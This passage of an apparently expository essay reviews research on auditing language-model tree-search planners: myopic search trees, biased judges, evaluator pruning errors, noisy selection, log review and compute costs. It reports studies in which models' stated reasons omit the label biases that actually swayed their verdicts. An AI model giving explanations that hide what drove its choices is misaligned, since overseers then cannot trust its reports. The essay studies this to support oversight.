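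The third check is to change a branch and see whether the choice changes. In the Game of 24 example, the step that left 6, 9 and 13 took second place with one "sure" and two "maybe" verdicts. The step that left 4, 10 and 22 came third with three "maybe" verdicts. Their order depended on one of the twelve verdicts. If the single "sure" had been "maybe", the two steps would have tied. If it had been "impossible", the controller would instead have kept 4, 10 and 22, which cannot make 24. Changing a score takes only arithmetic, but changing the wording of a thought requires new model calls for that node and everything below it.

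These checks are possible because the controller's code is a rule that determines its choice from the scores and counts alone. The checks don't explain why the generator proposed those thoughts and not others, which may involve latent planning. But when a model searches in its own text, no such rule determines even its choice among the alternatives it wrote.

### Trees that models write but don't use

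In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues examined how the search a model writes out relates to its final move. They used four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board until one lines up four. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and had GPT-5 turn each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the hand transcription exactly in 75% of these, and the median error in the rest was one node.

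The trees were shallow, with the deepest line in a trace averaging 1.78 plies across the models (a ply is one move by one player). Earlier research estimated four to six plies for human players of the same game. The comparison is rough because those researchers inferred human depths from the moves people made, while the models' depths come from what they wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no measurable difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves considered.

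They then asked which parts of a tree best predicted the model's move. They compared four formulas that all score board positions with a function h, which counts patterns such as three in a row.

- The full-tree formula scores the end of each line and passes the values back to the first move by minimax.
- The myopic formula scores the position right after each first move in the tree and ignores everything deeper.
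- The discount formula gives each position a value of (1 − γ)h plus γ times the value of the best reply, so γ sets how much the deeper nodes count.
- The no-tree formula scores every legal first move, whether or not the model considered it.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's reply brings that down to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the reply brings it down to 1. The full-tree formula picks B, the myopic formula picks A, and the discount formula picks A when γ is below 3/7.

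The myopic formula fitted better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. When the two predicted different moves, the myopic formula was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree formula on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree formula did worst, so the list of first moves in a trace carries information about the choice.

This result could mean that h poorly approximates how the models judge positions. In a second experiment, which avoids that problem, the researchers cut paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again from what remained.

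| Text removed from the trace | Turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | Between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the first move put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs put back too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

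The written analysis clearly affects which move the models choose, but nearly all of the effect comes from the paragraphs about the first move. The deeper look-ahead accounts for at most 2.1 percentage points. Even with all analysis of the chosen move removed, the models picked it again on about 40 to 68% of turns, so the choice also depended on either the remaining text or the models' own computation.

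The study covers one game and only models whose full traces are public, most of them from 2025. Still, someone who read these traces as explanations would often have credited the models with foresight that did not affect the move. In a controller's tree, the backup rule uses the values of the deep nodes, so a leaf worth −3 lowers the value of the moves above it whether or not it would have influenced the language model's own choice.

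### Scores and their stated reasons

The same gap can occur inside the evaluator. A prompted evaluator usually writes a few sentences before or after its score, but the controller's rule doesn't connect the score to those sentences.

To test whether a model's stated reasons reveal what influenced its choice, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and explain why. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. When GPT-4o judged factual answers, swapping the dates changed how often it chose the first text by 30 percentage points, yet none of its reasons mentioned them. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for factual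 answers but only 5% for creative writing, although they influenced its choices about equally in both. An audit that looked for bias only in the written reasons would have missed most of these effects.

Those models are old, but newer ones still have part of the problem. Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of two answers hardly affects current language model judges, but that emotional tone and citations sway them as much as they swayed models from 2024. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In a planner with such an evaluator, the tone of a thought could determine whether the search keeps it.

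Reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) observed this in five small open models that compared summaries under true and false labels. To fix this, they had the judge first write notes with quoted evidence, forbade it to edit them, and told it to score from the notes alone. In one test, they showed false labels, took a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. Judges using the ordinary procedure changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5 to 22% for judges with locked notes. Having judges reason through a list of criteria did not have the same benefit, and made them more susceptible to padded text than having no list.

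A planner could apply the idea more strictly by using two evaluator calls. The first would read the node and write notes, and the second would see only the notes and return the score. The score would then depend on recorded reasons, although the notes could still leave out what had influenced the first call's assessment.

### Solutions the search threw away

A log can fully explain a choice even when the choice was wrong. In the crossword test, Yao and colleagues had the controller submit the deepest node it had reached, or the first of these if several tied. This rule solved four of the 20 puzzles. The search had visited correct solutions to seven, so in three puzzles the controller had recorded the correct solution but submitted something else. Anyone who knows the answers can find this fault by reading the log.

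Faults in pruning are harder to find. For the three puzzles that the search solved only without pruning, the log of the pruned search shows a branch ending where some word was judged impossible, so the solution never appears. To discover the error, an auditor has to reopen the pruned node and continue the search from there. Removing pruning altogether did not solve the problem, because the controller then submitted only one of the four correct solutions it found.

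Yu, Li and Wang (2025) did this kind of check on a large scale in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran beam search on mathematics problems using trained evaluators and 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a partial solution as viable if the model reached the right answer from it in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts, depending on the problem set. In 77 to 89% of failed searches, the evaluator had at some point discarded every viable candidate. The remaining failures came from the generator. This method needs known answers and many extra model calls, so it suits a test set better than a planner in daily use.

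### Why one branch did better than another

Two sibling drafts of an argument, one scoring 0.8 and the other 0.6, may differ in structure, subject, tone and hundreds of individual words, and the log doesn't show which difference affected the scores. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, attribute this to how planners branch. The generator samples one token at a time, so a decision such as "give an example here" never appears in the log as a decision.

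In this planner, a model first picks an action from a fixed list, such as giving an example or discussing a particular subtopic. The program then supplies the opening words of the next thought, such as "For example", and the generator continues the text. Each branch therefore comes with a sequence of named actions. A language model checked the steps and found the chosen structure in 99.7% of them and the chosen subtopic in 87.8%.

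With such records, researchers can look for patterns across many trees. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments from 20 trees and fitted two kinds of regression to the scores that language model judges gave them. One used only which actions appeared in an argument. The other also used the actions' positions and which action followed which, and it predicted the scores of new arguments better. This second kind also helped find good sequences that the search had not tried. Arguments written from these sequences beat randomly chosen ones in 78.7% of comparisons between texts of similar length.

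The regression finds associations, not causes. The planner picks each action based on the earlier ones, so an action may look effective only because it tends to follow a good opening. Bamberger and colleagues propose assigning actions at random to separate an action's own effect from that of the opening. The method also needs a model that lets the user write the start of its reply, which the public interfaces of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't allow. The scores also partly reflect taste. In a study with 288 people, the judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, but two people agreed with each other on only 56.0%.

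Other parts of the record also explain less about why a search succeeded than they seem to. Wei and colleagues note that planners focused on final answers give intermediate nodes little reward, so their logs show which answers scored well but little about which steps helped. Visit counts can mislead too, because ordinary Monte Carlo search counts related lines of reasoning as if they were unrelated, according to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026). If three rewordings of one approach get ten visits each and a second approach gets 20, the second appears to be preferred, although the search spent 30 visits on the first. The paper replaces these counts with learned ones that related branches share. This reduces repeated exploration, but an auditor would then need the trained component as well as the log to recompute a choice.

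### How search selects for errors

A winning node's score is less trustworthy than an average node's, because the winner is more likely to have been overrated. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the evaluator adds independent, normally distributed noise to each score. The table shows how much the evaluator overrates the winner on average.

| Number of candidates | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations of the noise |
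|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If every candidate is really worth 0.5 and the noise in the evaluator's scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 100 scores will be about 0.75. The log will show a clear winner even though the candidates are equally good and the evaluator is unbiased on each one. If the candidates' true quality varies as much as the noise, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is still noise.

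A second evaluator with independent errors would score that winner at about 0.5, exposing the inflation. If its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first evaluator's, it would score the winner at about 0.70, and the auditor would see a gap of only 0.05. For the same reason, averaging three verdicts from one model helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Random noise in the evaluator's scores inflates the winning score but does not make the choice worse than a random pick. The choice can become worse than that when the evaluator's largest errors favor bad candidates, because a wider search is more likely to find such a candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for the simplest kind of search, which samples N complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Quality first rises with N and then falls. With a correction that treats the scores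 pessimistically, quality kept improving as N grew. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, guided search did better with few samples, but plain repeated sampling overtook it as the number of samples grew.

Small errors can also build up along a path without any node looking wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c. All strings without a c are equally good, but the evaluator overrates every acceptable partial string that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. A program that picks each letter in proportion to these scores will write a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%, which an auditor would hardly notice at one node. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, a deviation of nearly five standard deviations. An auditor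 can detect the bias only by comparing many choices or whole outputs. The paper's algorithm limits this bias by sometimes erasing the latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores.

### How much of a log people and models can review

By the earlier count, a single Game of 24 puzzle takes 276 model calls. Larger searches produce more text than a person will read. Feng and colleagues set a cap of 51,200 tokens for one school mathematics problem. That is about 38,000 words, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute.

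Summaries take less time to read but may not improve people's understanding much. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) condensed a model's decisions about harmful content into short sets of rules that closely matched its behavior. In a user study, people found these rules significantly more useful than simpler explanations, but their understanding of the model's policy improved only marginally.

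A reviewer can find common faults by reading a random sample of nodes. If 1% of nodes contain a fault the reviewer would recognize, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one node in 10,000 has the fault, the chance is about 3%. A sample with no recognized faults is therefore evidence that such faults are uncommon, but it can't rule out a single disastrous choice.

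A reviewer can learn more from the same effort by reading the chosen path along with the last node kept and the first node dropped at each level. In the Game of 24 count, this comes to at most nine of the 88 nodes. Irrelevant details also reverse close verdicts most often. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, such details reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. An emotional tone or a citation on the better answer reversed confident verdicts too, so the reviewer should still sample some nodes that won or lost by a wide margin.

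Software can review every node, repeating all the controller's arithmetic, confirming that no limit was exceeded and checking each equation in a Game of 24 log. Asking another language model whether the written reasons are correct is much less reliable, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found with explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation counted as valid if changing exactly the facts it named would reverse the denial. Three language model judges, asked whether the reasons were correct, gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56 to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, when guessing would give 50%.

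One of the judges did far better when asked whether the named changes would reverse the decision, ranking the valid explanation higher 97% of the time. An automated reviewer of a search log could likewise predict whether a node's score would change if a particular claim in the node were false. The auditor can test a sample of these predictions by altering the claim and rerunning the evaluator.

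## When external search is worth its cost

Developers have little reason to pay for a tree of model calls if the model can find the same answers more cheaply in one long reply. If they drop the tree, they also lose the limits it puts on planning. Visible search can therefore work as a safety measure only where it performs well for its cost.

A fair comparison gives each method the same computation. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the total as

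2·P_g·T_g + 2·P_e·T_e + C_v

where P_g and P_e are the numbers of parameters in the generator and evaluator, T_g and T_e are the tokens each one processes, and C_v is the cost of outside checks such as running a program. Many studies count only the generator's tokens. If a generator with 8 billion parameters and an evaluator with 7 billion process equally many tokens, that count misses almost half the cost. It also ignores waiting time. Independent samples can all run at once, but a tree search has to wait for scores before it knows which node to extend.

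### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared re-ranking, in which the generator writes several complete answers and the evaluator picks one, with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The generator was CodeLlama-13B, an open model that is now long outdated. It wrote database queries for two test sets, Spider and the harder Bird, and short Python programs for school mathematics problems.

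Chen and colleagues controlled evaluator accuracy by simulating an evaluator with access to the correct answers. It returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. At τ = 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than re-ranking on every test set. At τ = 0.9, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking.

Tree search probably needs a more accurate evaluator because it relies on more judgements. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time will judge ten steps in a row correctly in about 35% of cases, while one that is right 99% of the time will do so in about 90%.

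Chen and colleagues then used real models as evaluators. The table shows the percentage of database queries that returned the right result.

| Evaluator | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3 | 56.2 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B that sees the query's output | 70.3 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 21.7 |
| Simulated, always right | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

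Tree search outperformed re-ranking only with the perfect evaluator, and only the gain on Spider was statistically significant. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. With the fine-tuned evaluator, a Bird question took 266 seconds with tree search and 16 with re-ranking, mainly because tree search repeatedly completed whole programs to score their first lines.

The 90% threshold does not apply to every evaluator. The simulated evaluator made random mistakes, while a real one tends to repeat the same mistake on similar answers. When GPT-3.5 could see the output of each query, it ranked a correct query above a wrong one 90% of the time on Spider, but tree search scored 66% and re-ranking 67%.

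Later tests used evaluators trained to score reasoning steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) paired a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an evaluator of the same size. On a test of just 23 problems, picking the best of eight complete answers worked best, and tree search matched its accuracy only by using much more computation.

Tree search did better in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026), where the evaluator was trained on outcomes from the same kind of task. On the Game of 24, an AlphaZero-style search solved 84.3% of puzzles with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, while the best of 32 independent answers solved 54.1% with about 2,500. On school mathematics, the search led by only 56.0% to 53.4%, but it used fewer tokens.

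### What happens when the budget changes

Ugadiarov and colleagues also found that a larger budget could make the search worse. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 56.7% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 53.6% at 16,000–18,000. The search had concentrated most of its visits on a few first steps and then chosen the most visited one, so it may have missed better alternatives.

They fixed this with a rule called sequential halving. Given eight possible first steps and 24 simulations, the controller runs one simulation on each step and drops the worst four, then runs two on each of the remaining four and drops the worst two, then runs four on each of the last two. With this rule and a new source of random noise, but the same model and training, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4%.

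In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) studied why two published Tree of Thoughts methods respond poorly to changes in budget. They tested both methods with 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 500 competition-style problems and 1,319 school problems, using budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens.

DPTS is a Monte Carlo search method that needs many trials before its value estimates are reliable. With the smaller model and 3,000 tokens, it produced any answer, right or wrong, for only 29.4% of the competition-style problems. With 10,000 tokens, it answered 71.2%, and its accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

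The other method, SSDP, scores how similar sibling thoughts are in meaning. If two score above 0.75, it merges them and permanently discards one line of reasoning. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, SSDP produced an answer to 68.8% of the same problems, but it used only about 2,000 tokens however large the budget was. On the school problems, the smaller model's search ran out of nodes to expand in 1,308 of 1,319 cases. Mahila and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent different ideas as more alike, so the same threshold merges lines of reasoning that should stay separate.

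An engineer therefore can't tell much from the budget about how much searching will take place. SSDP stopped well short of its limit, while DPTS used about 4,000 tokens on average when the limit was 3,000. The program checked the limit only after each batch of expansions. Enforcing a strict limit would require reserving tokens before each call or cutting replies off partway.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) describes a search that starts wide and shifts to completing its best branches as its budget runs out. The controller multiplies the exploration term in the selection rule by ρ, the unused share of the budget. As ρ falls, the controller also increases a bonus for deeper unfinished nodes and opens new branches less readily.

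In the earlier worked example of Monte Carlo selection, child B won because its exploration term made up for its lower average. If the controller multiplied both exploration terms by ρ, it would switch to child A once less than 37% of the budget remained. An auditor would then need the remaining budget at every step to check the controller's choices.

The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH-500, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. In every column, the same trained evaluator picked the final answer.

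| Model | Independent samples | Ordinary Monte Carlo search | Budget-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode off | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Ordinary tree search scored lower than independent sampling with all three models, while the budget-guided version scored one to three points higher than independent sampling. These budgets exclude the evaluator's computation, so the small advantage might disappear if that computation were counted.

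Ordinary tree search clearly won on 120 physics questions, 32.6% to 24.0% for Qwen3-32B. But its evaluator completed each unfinished solution five times and compared the results with the correct answer, which a planner facing a new problem doesn't have. The result still supports Chen and colleagues' view that tree search is worthwhile when the evaluator is very good.

### Searching with fewer model calls

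The Game of 24 planner spent most of its calls on scoring. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, removed those calls and used the probabilities that the generator already assigns to its thoughts. Their controller always expands the node with the lowest value of

g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the node's depth and π(s) is the product of the probabilities of all the thoughts leading to it. A node at depth 3 with a probability of 0.2 has a cost of 15. A node at depth 1 with a probability of 0.1 has a cost of 10, so the controller expands it first.

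This method, Levin tree search, is guaranteed to expand at most g/π nodes before it reaches a finished answer, provided the sampled tree contains one at depth g to which the model assigns probability π. Suppose an answer takes three thoughts and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The search then needs at most 3/0.125 = 24 expansions, or 72 new thoughts if each expansion samples three.

The bound loosens quickly as thoughts get longer. If each thought has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the three thoughts together have a probability of about 0.0018, and the bound rises to about 1,700 expansions. The bound applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, and nobody can calculate it until the search finds an answer. The firm limit in this design is a separate cap on model queries.

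Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin search with depth-first search, using four small models on block-stacking, logic and sorting problems. The budgets were just large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Levin search did at least as well in every setting. Its largest lead was on logic problems with Llama-3.1-8B, at 70.4% to 49.0%. On four-step block-stacking problems with the same model, it led 28.6% to 19.0%.

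The experiments excluded Monte Carlo search as too wasteful for small budgets, and did not test independent samples. They also excluded the Game of 24, because the smallest model proposed invalid steps more than 40% of the time. The savings leave auditors with less information, since the log no longer contains an evaluator's verdicts or reasons, only the generator's own probabilities.

### Tree search as a training method

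DeepSeek tried using tree search in training, following AlphaZero's approach. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers prompted a model to mark its reasoning steps, searched over those steps with the help of a value model, trained both models on the resulting answers, and then repeated the cycle.

DeepSeek's developers met two obstacles when they tried tree search in training. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so they capped the number of extensions per node, but the search then got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. They also struggled to train a value model precise enough to improve the generator round after round. They instead rewarded complete chains of thought for correct final answers. The developers add that their failures don't prove that training with tree search is unworkable, and that the search can still help at run time when a good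 value model already exists.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to grow trees for training with less compute. In its experiments, Monte Carlo tree search produced at least one correct answer less often than independent sampling did for the same number of generated tokens. Monte Carlo tree search builds answers one step at a time, which takes many rounds of generation and makes poor use of software designed to write many long replies at once.

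EPTree first generates several complete answers, then goes back to the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and generates new endings from there. Two rounds are usually enough. In the training runs, each problem got six starting answers, two branching points in each and two new endings per point, or 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 answers. These used about as many tokens as 16 independent answers because they share their beginnings. EPTree beat both independent sampling and Monte Carlo search at every budget tested.

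The tree also shows which steps helped. Hou and colleagues score each step by the fraction of answers passing through it that are correct. They then add its gains over the whole problem's score and the previous step's score to get the reward. If the whole problem and the previous step both score 50% and the step scores 75%, the reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, before an adjustment for steps that appear in many answers.

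Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and coding tests after tree-based training, compared with 41.6% after training on independent samples. The gain was smaller, from 64.5% to 65.8%, for a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Tree-based training also used more computation, because each update used 30 answers per problem instead of 16.

*DeepSearch* (2025) is a more direct counterexample to DeepSeek's experience. It uses Monte Carlo tree search in the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reports record accuracy for that size, 62.95% on average, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Tree search can thus be worth its compute in training even where it is too slow for everyday use. But Hou and colleagues tested their models without a tree, so no controller limited or recorded the planning.

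### Trees against long replies

Most of these experiments compare tree search with other ways of using a model that does not reason at length. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used up much of the token budget. A comparison with a reasoning model on the same budget would be more relevant to the choice between a controller and a single long reply.

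*DeepSeek-R1* comes close to that comparison, but with majority voting in place of a tree. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though 16 answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. Unlike the branches of a tree, however, independent answers cannot build on one another. The two models also differ in ways other than how long they reason.

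Adding tree search did not improve Qwen3-30B-Thinking's results on the Game of 24, but the model had little room for improvement on that task. No published study appears to compare a tree planner with a reasoning model at equal total computation on a broad set of hard problems.

Reasoning models can still gain when an outside procedure selects among their answers. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 86.7% by majority vote. For 90.0% of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was right. DeepSeek's developers suggest that tree search could similarly add to long reasoning.

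### What an automatic check changes

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and a perfect check that uses no compute can test each step at once. A controller that retries every failed step needs to generate about 20 steps on average. If the check works only on finished solutions, one in 1,024 independent attempts succeeds on average, so finding a correct solution takes about 10,240 steps.

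The controller's advantage over independent attempts shrinks as the generator improves. At a 90% success rate per step, the controller needs about 11 steps and independent attempts need about 29, so the advantage falls from more than 500-fold to less than threefold. Better models therefore weaken the efficiency case for tree search, even when the check is perfect.

An imperfect check can help too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, CodeLlama-13B's accuracy as an evaluator on Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6% when its input included whether a database query ran and what the query returned. The check also made tree search faster, because the controller could discard broken queries early.

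The most successful uses of external search have reliable checks. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues find that search helps most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a numerical answer or run tests. They report typical gains of 10 to 40% in these areas, but the comparison is with a single answer, a weaker baseline than many independent samples. The programming systems they cover use feedback from compilers and tests, and one, VerMCTS, combines a language model and tree search with a program verifier. Other research systems use search to generate training data for medicine and chemistry.

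Checks differ in how much they prove. A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, and a wide search may find such a program. A formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which makes theorem proving especially suitable for search, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

Wei and colleagues find that search usually adds little to open-ended writing and other tasks without such a check. They also advise against it for short or easy problems, and when evaluation would use most of the budget. They describe the feedback autonomous agents get as mixed. The case for limiting a planner's foresight is strongest for these agents, which pursue long tasks in the outside world. But developers have less commercial reason to keep a tree search there than in mathematics or programming.
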